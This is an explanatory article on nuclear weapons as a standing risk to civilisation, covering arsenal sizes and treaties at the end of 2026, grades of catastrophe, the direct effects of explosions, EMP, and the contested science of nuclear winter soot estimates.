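# Nuclear weapons as a standing risk to civilisation, and whether the world is already technologically fragile

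## Nuclear arsenals today and the grades of catastrophe

Nuclear weapons are explosives that draw their energy from the nuclei of atoms. The United States built the first ones in 1945 and dropped two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No state has used one in war since. Nine states now together own about 12,000. Their governments mostly defend these arsenals as preventing large wars, while some scientists, philosophers and campaigners hold that they put industrial civilisation permanently at risk, because in any given year a crisis, a mistake or a deliberate decision could start a large nuclear exchange. If they are right, the world was already in a dangerous technological condition before anyone worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the danger from AI adds to that existing risk. Judging the claim requires estimating both the damage and the probability of such an exchange, and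 writers disagree widely about both.

### How the weapons and the threat work

In a fission weapon, a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 that absorbs a neutron usually splits in two, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. If the mass of material is large and dense enough, the splitting multiplies so fast that the reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. The main difficulty in building a bomb is getting the several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium it needs, because both are very hard and expensive to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes that difficulty as lucky for humanity.

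A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to compress and heat a second stage, where heavy forms of hydrogen fuse into helium and release far more energy than the fission explosion did. Engineers express a nuclear weapon's yield, the energy it releases, as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is a thousand tonnes of TNT, and a megaton is a million tonnes. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. The largest device ever tested, by the Soviet Union in 1961, yielded about 50 megatons, but most long-range warheads in today's arsenals yield roughly a hundred to several hundred kilotons.

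Governments keep nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making potential attackers expect unacceptable retaliation. Deterrence works only if the threat is believable and the potential attacker weighs consequences before acting, so it cannot prevent an accidental launch.

Deterrence also fails if an attacker can destroy the other side's weapons before they are launched. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, is therefore important. States get it by hiding some of their forces, especially on submarines at sea, or by moving missiles around on trucks. Striking first gains little when both sides have this capability. But if one side doubts its own, it has a reason to fire early in a crisis, and its opponent has a reason to fear that it will.

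Keeping missiles on high alert is another way to protect them from attack. Underground silos are in known locations, and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so Russia and the United States keep many missiles loaded and crewed to launch within minutes, before an incoming strike can destroy them. As a result, a president may have to decide whether to launch based on warning sensors alone, before anything has exploded. Pakistan accepts a slower launch by storing its warheads apart from its missiles, as India and China do with nearly all of theirs.

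### Warheads and treaties at the end of 2026

The standard public counts of nuclear warheads come from one small group of analysts. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, puts the world total at roughly 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, gives the same total. The two counts don't independently confirm each other, because Kristensen and Korda lead both efforts.

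The table below uses the federation's figures. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with aircraft to carry them. The military stockpile also includes stored warheads that the armed forces could still use, and the last column also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
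| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 0–12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | about 4,012 | about 9,745 | about 12,187 |

The American deployed figure includes about 100 bombs at bases in Europe. India's figure is a range because Kristensen and colleagues list no deployed Indian warheads, yet their reserve figure is 12 short of the stockpile. Those 12 are probably the few warheads that they say one Indian submarine might occasionally carry.

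About 2,100 of the deployed warheads are on high alert (2,100 to 2,200 according to the yearbook), and nearly all of them belong to Russia and the United States.

None of these numbers is exact. The American estimate builds on a stockpile figure that Washington declassified for September 2023. For a state like Israel, which publishes nothing, analysts work from sightings of missiles and bases and from how much plutonium and enriched uranium the state has probably made. The commander of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 usable warheads, but Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is closer. That gap of 200 is larger than the whole arsenal of several nuclear states, though it would hardly change estimates of the damage from a full-scale war. The uncertainty is likely to grow, because Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational forces in 2021 and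 France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too.

The world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen by about 83 per cent, mostly in the 1990s. It is still falling slowly, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The usable stockpile, meanwhile, grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, on the yearbook's estimate. It has now grown for nine years in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to about 620 in 2025, and the US defence department has projected that it will reach around 1,000 by 2030.

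The usable stockpile is a better guide to what a war could do now than a total that includes retired warheads, since warheads awaiting dismantlement would not be used in a war that began tomorrow. An 83 per cent cut in warheads also does not mean that the possible harm has fallen by the same proportion. There are several times as many deployed warheads as cities of more than a million people, so the arsenals could shrink much further before a shortage of warheads did much to protect those cities.

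Until February 2026, the New START treaty limited part of the American and Russian arsenals. Signed in 2010, it capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning warheads on intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. It also capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests reviving that second limit as a voluntary one for three countries. Russia declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. The figures in the table are higher because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while the federation's analysts count every weapon at a bomber base, so the difference is not evidence of cheating.

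The United States and Russia stopped exchanging public data in 2023, and New START then expired with no successor. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting the treaty's central limits while negotiators worked on a new agreement, but President Donald Trump turned him down. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) counts that decision among several squandered chances. The editorial argues for disarmament, but the sequence of events it relies on is not in dispute. The United States maintains that any new arms control should include China.

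Without the cap, either side could in principle put more warheads on missiles it already has. Russia alone holds an estimated 810 strategic warheads in reserve. Outsiders would find this harder to detect than a few years ago, because the treaty's declarations were their best source of information.

Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. The last of the four points in their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers nuclear weapons in two sentences. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they set no limits or timetable. Putin conceded afterwards that the declaration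 had no ambitious goals and would bind nobody, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported.

It would be a mistake to read much into the wording, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that five nuclear powers, including China, Russia and the United States, affirmed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Xi's statement for the summit did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The same article identifies this as a possible shift, but one omission is weak evidence that the policy has changed.

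Officials soon lowered expectations. On 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were currently no grounds for saying that nuclear arms control talks would resume (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026). Six days later Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reported a Kremlin aide, Yuri Ushakov, as saying that the three countries had not yet planned any separate consultations on nuclear risk, though their diplomats could arrange further steps themselves.

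The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches and run round-the-clock centres for urgent messages. China has a launch-notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States. The European Council on Foreign Relations regards a launch-notification agreement among all three countries as one of the more feasible next steps. It would lower the chance of a misunderstanding without changing the arsenals.

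### Four grades of harm

People who write about nuclear war often say it would "end civilisation" or "destroy the world", but they use these phrases for outcomes that differ by billions of deaths. Four terms help distinguish these outcomes.

Civilisational devastation is the mildest of the grades of catastrophe. Bostrom defines it as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall in world output of more than half that lasts for more than a decade. With about 8.3 billion people alive, 15 per cent is roughly 1.2 billion. No event in the past century came close to either threshold. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the people then living, and the Great Depression cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent.

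Bostrom chose these thresholds to mark when the harm from a technology would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, such as much heavier surveillance or some form of world government. He thought a disaster well short of extinction would be bad enough. The thresholds are therefore useful for arguments about policy, but they are a poor guide to whether civilisation would survive, because an event can pass either one and leave most of humanity alive and most countries functioning.

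Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours fought a war, and the war and the famine that followed killed 1.5 billion people. That death toll would be well above the threshold for civilisational devastation. It would not be industrial collapse, though, if power stations, refineries and ports on other continents kept running. Industrial collapse is the worldwide loss of the power, fuel, transport and manufacturing systems on which present populations depend. It would kill people the war itself had not harmed, because very few of them could feed themselves without fuel, fertiliser and freight.

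Even a complete industrial collapse need not be permanent, so it need not be an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom defines as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent loss of its potential to achieve anything of value. If electricity grids and fuel supplies failed everywhere and most people died within a few years, it would be the worst event in history for everyone who lived through it. But if the survivors' descendants rebuilt an industrial society after four centuries, the collapse would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have kept its long-term prospects.

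Extinction, the death of every human being, is only one kind of existential catastrophe. A world dictatorship that could never fall, and that kept its subjects in misery for as long as the species lasted, would permanently destroy most of what humanity could have achieved while billions of people went on living, possibly with industry intact. So the four terms do not form a strict scale in which each grade includes the ones below it. An existential catastrophe can happen without an industrial collapse, although in a nuclear war such a collapse is the most likely route to one.

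The distinctions matter because evidence for one grade is often very weak evidence for the next. A war that killed five billion people would exceed Bostrom's population threshold about four times over but leave more than three billion survivors. Researchers can roughly estimate deaths from blast, fire and hunger with physical models. It is harder to predict whether the survivors would keep or rebuild an industrial economy, because nobody has observed societies under such conditions, and harder still to predict whether a failure to rebuild would be permanent. Showing that a war would kill five billion people is therefore not enough to show that it would end humanity, because the remaining steps in the argument have the least support.

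Three questions remain. The first is how likely a nuclear war is and how far up these grades it would reach. The second is whether having lived with nuclear danger since 1945 should make people less alarmed about the danger that advanced AI adds, or more alarmed, because each could make the other worse. The third is whether humanity could go back to living without industrial technology, if that is the source of the trouble, and whether this would be any better, since a permanent return might itself count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition.

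## What nuclear explosions destroy directly

How bad a nuclear war would be depends first on what the explosions destroy, before any effect on the climate. The physics has long been mostly settled, because the nuclear powers exploded hundreds of weapons in the open air and measured the results. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, is still a standard public account.

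When a weapon explodes in the air, about 50 per cent of its energy goes into blast, 35 per cent into heat and light, and 15 per cent into nuclear radiation. These figures come from *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb*, a Cipher Brief column about the National Academies' study *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

### Heat, blast and radiation

The heat arrives first, because it travels at the speed of light. *A Nuclear Weapon over Detroit or Leningrad*, a chapter of the OTA report, estimates that on a clear day a one-megaton explosion causes third-degree burns, which destroy the skin, up to 8 km away, and second-degree burns, which blister it, up to 10 km away. Haze greatly shortens these distances, and any wall or tree that casts a shadow gives some protection. On a winter night less than 1 per cent of people might be in direct view of the fireball, compared with more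 than 25 per cent on a sunny summer weekend. The chapter therefore estimates that a one-megaton attack on Detroit would cause between 1,000 and 190,000 burn deaths.

Heat also starts fires, and so do the gas lines and furnaces that the blast breaks. It is highly uncertain whether these fires would merge into a firestorm, a single fire that sucks in violent winds and kills most people within its area, including those in shelters. Hiroshima had a firestorm, and fire completely destroyed 63 per cent of the damaged buildings there, while blast alone accounted for 5 per cent, according to The Cipher Brief. But a firestorm probably needs at least 39 kg of burnable material per square metre. Hamburg, which burned in 1943, had about 156 kg, while *A Nuclear Weapon over Detroit or Leningrad* gives a typical American suburb only about 10 kg. Some experts therefore doubt that American cities would burn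 in this way. Whether firestorms form also affects how much soot a war would produce.

The blast wave follows some seconds later. Engineers measure its strength by overpressure, the rise in air pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi). At 5 psi ordinary houses collapse and the wind reaches about 255 km/h. OTA estimates that a one-megaton weapon exploding 2.4 km up produces 5 psi at 7.0 km from the point directly below it. Most factories collapse within 4.8 km of that point, and flying glass is still dangerous at 18.6 km.

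The human body can withstand up to 30 psi of blast pressure, so most people killed by the blast die because buildings fall on them or the wind throws them against something. Under OTA's assumptions, more than half of the people whose houses collapse at around 5 psi survive. Some analysts still count everyone inside the 5-psi circle as dead and everyone outside it as alive, assuming that the survivors inside offset the deaths outside.

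Prompt radiation, the burst of gamma rays and neutrons from the explosion, usually doesn't reach as far as blast or heat. A dose of 450 rem kills about half the people who receive it. A one-megaton explosion on the ground gives unprotected people a lethal dose out to 2.7 km, but by 3.2 km the dose has dropped to about 50 rem, too little to cause noticeable illness. Few people that close would survive the blast. With much smaller weapons, radiation can kill farther out than blast or heat.

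Fallout depends mostly on the height of the explosion. If the fireball touches the ground, it scoops up soil and makes it radioactive, and the wind carries the dust in a long plume. After a ground burst in Detroit, a north-west wind would drop enough fallout on Cleveland, some 150 km away, to cause acute radiation sickness in people who neither left nor sheltered. An explosion high enough to keep the fireball off the ground produces very little local fallout. An air burst does more damage to a city, but crushing a missile silo requires a ground burst, so the worst fallout might come from attacks on military targets.

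Fallout weakens quickly. Each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion cuts its intensity about tenfold, so a place receiving 1,000 rem per hour after one hour would receive 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. By that rule, someone who stays in a good shelter for the first two days avoids more than half of the total dose they would otherwise have received. The worst parts of the plume would still exceed peacetime safety limits for about ten years.

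In the 1950s, many people feared that fallout would kill everyone on Earth, and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* spread that fear. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that scientists later found fallout to be too limited in area, duration and amount to kill everyone. OTA estimated that 72 air bursts of 40 kilotons each would eventually cause between 6,000 and 60,000 cancer deaths. That toll would be terrible by peacetime standards, but most nuclear wars would kill far more people immediately.

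### Electromagnetic pulse

Gamma rays from a nuclear explosion also knock electrons loose from the air, and the moving electrons produce an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a surge that can induce thousands of volts in wires and antennas. The strongest pulse from an explosion near the ground falls mostly within the area that the blast destroys. But the pulse from an explosion more than about 30 km up can reach hundreds or thousands of kilometres, with little or no blast damage below. A few weapons could therefore disturb the electricity supply of a continent.

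The first part of the electromagnetic pulse lasts a tiny fraction of a second and can burn out electronics, including the relays that protect power lines. A slower part lasts for minutes and drives currents through long transmission lines, much as a solar storm does. These currents can overheat large transformers or make the grid's voltage collapse. In 1962 an American test 400 km above the Pacific put out some streetlights in Honolulu, about 1,400 km away, though the rest of Hawaii's power supply kept working. This is only weak evidence that a modern grid would survive, because Hawaii had short power lines and almost no microelectronics at the time.

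The most alarming claim came from William Graham and Peter Pry, who had both worked on a commission that Congress set up to study the threat. They told Congress in 2017 that an EMP attack could black out the United States indefinitely and kill up to 90 per cent of Americans within a year. Scouras, who also served on the commission's staff, writes that many people misread its findings. The commission concluded that an EMP attack could cause a catastrophe, not that it would.

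The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body funded largely by utilities, modelled the grid and produced much lower estimates of the damage. In 2017 it found that the slow part of the pulse from a single weapon would put only 3 to 14 large transformers at risk of overheating, depending on where the weapon exploded. Its fuller 2019 study concluded that one high-altitude explosion could black out several states but probably not the whole country. Utilities would have to pay for stronger protection, so the institute's funders have an interest in low estimates. The institute also modelled only one explosion, whereas a serious attacker might use several and bomb power stations as well.

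Both sides expect that a pulse could cause a regional blackout. A year-long nationwide blackout is much less certain, and the 90 per cent figure depends on it. Scouras says the effects could range from minor disturbances to complete collapse of the grid. Nobody can narrow that range much without testing a modern grid under a real pulse.

### How much land the arsenals could flatten

Blast follows a simple scaling law. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of the radius, so it takes eight times the energy to produce the same overpressure twice as far away. If *W* is the yield in megatons, and the weapon explodes at a suitable height, the 5-psi radius in kilometres is roughly

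$$R = 7.0 \times W^{1/3}$$

The area in which a nuclear explosion flattens houses grows with the two-thirds power of its yield. A 100-kiloton weapon has a tenth of the energy of a one-megaton weapon but flattens houses nearly half as far away, out to about 3.2 km, over an area of about 33 km². Ten such weapons cover about twice the area of a single one-megaton weapon, which is one reason many modest warheads suit military planners better than a few huge ones.

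The formula predicts 9 km² of destruction for the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb and 12 km² for the 21-kiloton Nagasaki bomb. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* puts the actual areas at about 13 km² and 7 km². Hiroshima lost more than predicted because of its firestorm, and Nagasaki lost less because hills sheltered part of the city. The formula is therefore roughly right, but fire and terrain can change the area destroyed by about half in either direction.

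Two thousand 100-kiloton air bursts whose blast areas didn't overlap would flatten about 66,000 km², slightly more than the area of Lithuania and about 0.04 per cent of the Earth's land. *Nuclear bomb and public health* takes 550 kilotons as the most common yield among Russia's strategic weapons, and 2,000 explosions of that size would flatten about 0.14 per cent. Even if, unrealistically, every warhead in the world yielded a megaton and each fell on a separate patch of land, the total would be only about 1.3 per cent. Including lighter damage, down to broken windows at 1 psi, would make any of these areas about seven times as large.

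Nuclear arsenals could not come close to destroying the world by blast alone, although people sometimes say they could destroy it several times over. If nuclear war threatens civilisation, it must be because people and industry are concentrated in a small part of the land, because networks fail far from the explosions, or because smoke spreads around the globe.

### Estimates of direct deaths

The death toll depends heavily on where the attacker aims, because population density varies so much. A circle of 33 km² might contain a thousand people in farmland and more than half a million in the middle of a dense Asian city. CSIA (1990), a primer from Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, estimated that 100 warheads would kill 3 to 11 million Americans if aimed at nuclear forces, 11 to 29 million if aimed at key industries, and 25 to 66 million if aimed to kill as many people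 as possible.

*Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) models a regional war in which India uses 100 weapons against cities and Pakistan uses 150, and estimates that 50 to 125 million people could die. A conference abstract of the same work, *Rapid Expansion of Nuclear Arsenals by Pakistan and India*, gives about 50 million deaths for 15-kiloton weapons, almost 100 million for 50 kilotons and about 125 million for 100 kilotons. Raising the yield from 15 to 100 kilotons multiplies the flattened area by about 3.5 but the deaths by only 2.5, presumably because the larger areas overlap and take in thinly populated suburbs.

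Alliance for Science's *What the science says* (2022) describes a common scenario, dating from 2008, for a war between the United States and Russia. Russia explodes 2,200 warheads on Western countries, and the United States explodes 1,100 on Russia and 1,100 on China, with an average yield of 100 kilotons. The article gives 770 million direct deaths. Later work on the same scenario gives 360 million, possibly because the older figure includes the injured. Either number would be the worst loss of life in history, though the explosions would flatten only roughly 0.1 per cent of the world's land. The lower figure is about 4 per cent of the people now alive and the higher about 9 per cent, both below Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for civilisational devastation. A war could more easily cross his threshold for lost output, since the countries under attack produce more than half of world output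 today.

A scenario that spreads thousands of warheads over cities is close to the worst case. *Updated estimates of the severity of a nuclear war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives about 88 million expected deaths, even on its more pessimistic assumptions about attacks on cities. That figure is an average over possible wars. An even chance of 20 million or 156 million deaths would give the same average, so it is a poor guide to what a war on cities would do. An earlier post it draws on, *How many people would be killed as a direct result*, also counts only deaths from blast and radiation.

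Analysts disagree about how much each side would aim at cities. The National Academies committee examined a war with 2,000 warheads and assumed that most would go to military targets and that accurate, lower-yield weapons would do less harm to civilians. The Cipher Brief's columnist replies that American planners in 1945 called Hiroshima an important army depot. He has a point, since many bases, ports and command centres are in or near cities. OTA found that even an attack on missile silos, submarine ports and bomber bases might kill up to 20 million people.

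The number of deaths also depends on how much warning people get. OTA collected government estimates of American deaths in an all-out Soviet attack, which ranged from 20–55 million to 155–165 million, depending largely on whether people had left the cities and found shelter. These estimates cover only the first 30 days, so they leave out people who would die later of their injuries or because the economy had stopped working.

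### Losses that would spread to countries outside the war

*A Nuclear Weapon over Detroit or Leningrad* shows how much a damaged city depends on outside help. A one-megaton explosion on the ground in Detroit would kill about 220,000 people and injure more than 400,000, leaving the area with usable hospital beds for about 1 per cent of the injured. Even so, in the chapter's scenario, electricity returns to the edge of the damaged area within a day, as repair crews drive in from neighbouring states. That is reasonable if Detroit is the only city attacked. In a large war, the neighbouring states would need their own crews, and nobody would have enough spare parts.

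An attacker could also choose targets because an economy cannot do without them. OTA studied a hypothetical Soviet attack on American oil refineries that used ten missiles carrying eighty one-megaton warheads. It would destroy 64 per cent of the country's refining capacity and kill more than 5 million people, though the planners did not aim to kill anyone. The areas exposed to at least 5 psi of blast pressure would cover little more than 0.1 per cent of American land. The attack would also damage many ports that handle imported oil and the petrochemical plants that cluster around refineries. OTA found that a matching American attack would destroy 73 per cent of Soviet refining capacity.

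Other essential industries are similarly concentrated. Large transformers, which connect power stations to long-distance lines, can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Manufacturers build them to order, and buyers often wait two years or more even in peacetime. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Nitrogen fertiliser comes from large chemical plants that mostly run on natural gas or coal, and Russia, China and the United States are among the biggest producers.

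Brazil, for example, has no nuclear weapons and might well escape attack in a war between Russia and the United States. But it imports about 85 per cent of its fertiliser, much of it from Russia and China, and roughly a quarter of its diesel, largely from Russia and the United States. Within weeks of a war, truckers and farmers would be short of fuel. At the next planting, farmers would have much less fertiliser, and harvests would fall. Over the following years, power stations and factories would run out of foreign spare parts. Brazil would also lose China, the main buyer of its soybeans, and with it much of the money for any remaining imports. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes the same chain in general terms, including how shortages of fertiliser and pesticides would cut harvests on top of any damage from the climate.

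Brazil would have ways to adapt. It refines most of its own fuel, makes ethanol from sugar cane and normally exports a great deal of food, which it could keep at home. A country that imports both its grain and its fuel, such as Lebanon, would have far fewer options. Any estimate of the combined effect of these losses worldwide is largely guesswork. The National Academies committee's co-chairs, Antonio Busalacchi and Meng-Dawn Cheng, write in their preface that earlier research had not quantified what a nuclear war would do to buildings, transport, food supply and commerce.

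OTA judged that the United States could recover economically from the refinery attack, at immense cost. But that attack spared most other American industry and the rest of the world. After a full-scale war, a country rebuilding its refineries would need steel, transformers and control systems from factories that the war had destroyed.

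## Nuclear winter and famine

Smoke from a nuclear war could harm countries that no weapon hit. If enough soot from burning cities rose into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather, it would dim the sun around the world for years. Scientists call the resulting cold and darkness nuclear winter. In the most severe published estimate, the resulting famine kills more than ten times as many people as the explosions do. Other researchers think too little soot would rise that high to change the climate much.

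Researchers disagree mainly about the fires. The National Academies committee judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand much less about how cities would burn and how people would respond. Because the fires come first, an error in estimating them carries through to every estimate of cooling, harvests and deaths.

### From a burning city to the stratosphere

The soot injection, the mass of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere, is the product of a handful of factors. The first five below follow the standard formula for smoke from fires, which the National Academies committee recommends for comparing studies, and the last allows for soot that never gets high enough:

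$$M = n \times a \times F \times c \times e \times s$$

Here *n* is the number of explosions that start large fires, *a* is the area each one burns, *F* is the fuel load (the mass of burnable material per square metre), *c* is the share of that fuel that burns, *e* is the mass of soot per kilogram of burned fuel, and *s* is the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. Researchers usually give the result in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes.

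The area burned depends on whether the explosion's heat or its blast determines where fires start. Heat spreads out over a growing sphere, so in clear air the area that receives enough heat to ignite grows roughly in proportion to the yield. The Hiroshima firestorm covered about 12 km². Scaled up in proportion to yield, a 100-kiloton weapon would burn nearly 80 km², while houses would collapse over only about 33 km². Haze and hills reduce the burned area, and wind can spread the fire well beyond where it started.

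Cities' fuel loads are uncertain. A 1991 survey estimated that American cities average 14 to 21 kg of fuel per square metre, with about 13 in residential districts and 44 in industrial ones. Brian Toon's group, which produced the regional war study described earlier, instead assumes about 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant, so its estimates rise with population density. A later study of Washington, DC, found 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on the district.

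A firestorm burns nearly everything in its area. For other city fires, published studies mostly assume that half to three-quarters of the fuel burns. The share could be much lower where concrete buildings collapse and bury their contents. Most climate studies assume that every explosion causes a firestorm, which the committee considers unlikely. The usual test for a firestorm requires the 39 kg of fuel per square metre already mentioned, half the buildings alight at once, light winds and a burning area of more than 1.3 km². The fuel figure is uncertain because it is only an estimate of the fuel load at Hiroshima, the lowest of the known cases.

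Toon and his colleagues assume that each kilogram of burned fuel gives off 20 grams of black carbon, the dark, light-absorbing part of smoke. Measurements of burning buildings average about 8 grams, and forest fires give off about half a gram. Burning oil from the Deepwater Horizon spill gave off 39 to 53 grams. A city full of fuel tanks and plastics might therefore exceed the average for buildings, but nobody has measured the soot from a modern city burning all at once.

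The last factor, the share that reaches the stratosphere, matters because the stratosphere has almost no rain. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow remove most particles within days or weeks. Fresh soot repels water, but within a day or so it picks up coatings that help it form cloud droplets and fall out. In the stratosphere, 37 per cent of volcanic particles remain after about two years, so some of the haze lasts much longer.

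A plume rises because it is hot. Moisture can lift it several kilometres further because water vapour releases heat as it condenses, but condensation also produces rain, which washes out some of the soot. Strong winds mix in cool air and keep the plume lower. The fire only has to lift the soot to the upper troposphere, where dark smoke absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and keeps rising. After the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, satellites tracked smoke rising from 14 km to 30 km between January and March.

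The National Academies committee used those bushfires to estimate the share of smoke that reaches the stratosphere, and got 28 per cent, with an uncertainty of 27 percentage points. Toon's group has usually assumed about 80 per cent. Bushfires are an imperfect guide, because many of the Australian fires never produced a tall plume, while a firestorm would. But black smoke does not always rise high. When Kuwait's oil wells burned in 1991, the astronomer Carl Sagan feared that the smoke would disrupt harvests across South Asia. Most of it stayed in the lower few kilometres of the atmosphere, and the effects were regional.

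The table below applies the formula to 1,000 explosions of 100 kilotons each over cities, using values within the ranges given above. The middle column is only an illustration, since nobody has good grounds for picking a best estimate.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned per explosion | 33 km² | 50 km² | 80 km² |
| Fuel load | 15 kg/m² | 25 kg/m² | 40 kg/m² |
| Share of fuel burned | 50% | 60% | 75% |
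| Soot per kilogram burned | 8 g | 12 g | 20 g |
| Share reaching the stratosphere | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Soot injection | 0.6 Tg | 4.5 Tg | 38 Tg |

In the middle column, the fires cover 50,000 km² holding 1,250 Tg of fuel. Of that, 750 Tg burns and gives off 9 Tg of soot, half of which reaches the stratosphere. No factor in the high column is more than about 2.7 times its value in the low column, yet the result is 65 times as large. Raising each of the five factors by 60 per cent would multiply the soot tenfold, because 1.6⁵ is about 10.5.

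Some of the errors would probably cancel out if they were independent, but they may not be. A district with more fuel is more likely to have a firestorm, which burns more of the fuel and lifts the smoke higher. A city could therefore be near the high column on several factors at once, or near the low column on all of them.

### Why the main studies disagree

The idea of nuclear winter became famous in 1983 through a paper nicknamed TTAPS, after its authors Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. In its main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons burned about 5,000 Tg of flammable material in cities and large areas of forest and grassland. The fires gave off 225 Tg of smoke, including about 70 Tg of black carbon. TTAPS concluded that temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C.

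The TTAPS model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it left out the winds that carry warmth from the oceans to the land. Three-dimensional models later in the 1980s gave milder cooling, though still enough to ruin harvests. TTAPS also put most of its smoke fairly low in the atmosphere. According to the National Academies committee, only about 3.5 Tg of black carbon from its city fires reached the stratosphere. Today's arsenals are far smaller than those of 1983, yet the worst modern scenario puts about forty times as much black carbon in the stratosphere. The modern case for nuclear winter therefore depends much more than TTAPS did on soot reaching the stratosphere and staying there for years.

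That worst case comes from *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, a 2019 paper by Joshua Coupe and colleagues. They used a modern climate model to simulate the years after 150 Tg of soot was placed near the bottom of the stratosphere. In the simulation, much of the Northern Hemisphere stayed below freezing in summer. Other researchers had got similar results in 2007 with an older model and the same amount of soot. Because both teams started with 150 Tg, their agreement is good evidence about the effects of that much soot, but not about whether a war would produce it.

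The 150 Tg figure corresponds to the American-Russian war described earlier, with 4,400 explosions. That many explosions would produce about 170 Tg with the high values in the table, 20 Tg with the middle values, and less than 3 Tg with the low values. The war would also involve more weapons than Russia and the United States now have deployed combined, aimed where fuel is plentiful. This scenario is possible, but close to the worst that present arsenals could do.

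Scientists at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, by contrast found no nuclear winter when they simulated a smaller war. *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), by Jon Reisner and colleagues, considers 100 explosions of 15 kilotons each in India and Pakistan. The university researchers' standard estimate for such a war is 5 Tg of soot in the stratosphere. Reisner's team simulated how a fire would spread and how its plume would rise, which earlier studies had mostly assumed. With a fuel load of about 10 kg per square metre, the fires stayed too weak to lift much soot.

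One assumption by Reisner's team, however, overstated the soot. They had no model of how soot forms, so they assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which is far more than any real fire gives off. Even with that assumption, and without the rubble that would smother some of the flames, the 100 fires produced only 3.7 Tg in total. Ordinary wildfires emit about 2 to 4 Tg of black carbon every year without causing a global winter, because most of it stays low in the atmosphere. The National Academies committee noted that a realistic soot figure would have made the climate effect in Reisner's study negligible.

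In their 2019 reply, Alan Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen criticised Reisner's team for using the fuel load of an Atlanta suburb when the weapons would fall on some of the most crowded cities in the world. They also objected that the simulated fire ran for only 40 minutes, while Hamburg burned for five or six hours, and that the model left out the heat from condensing water. Reisner's team responded by simulating a fire with more than 700 kg of fuel per square metre. This produced a firestorm, but only about 6 per cent of the soot reached the stratosphere. The team also argued that the concrete buildings of South Asian cities would collapse and burn poorly.

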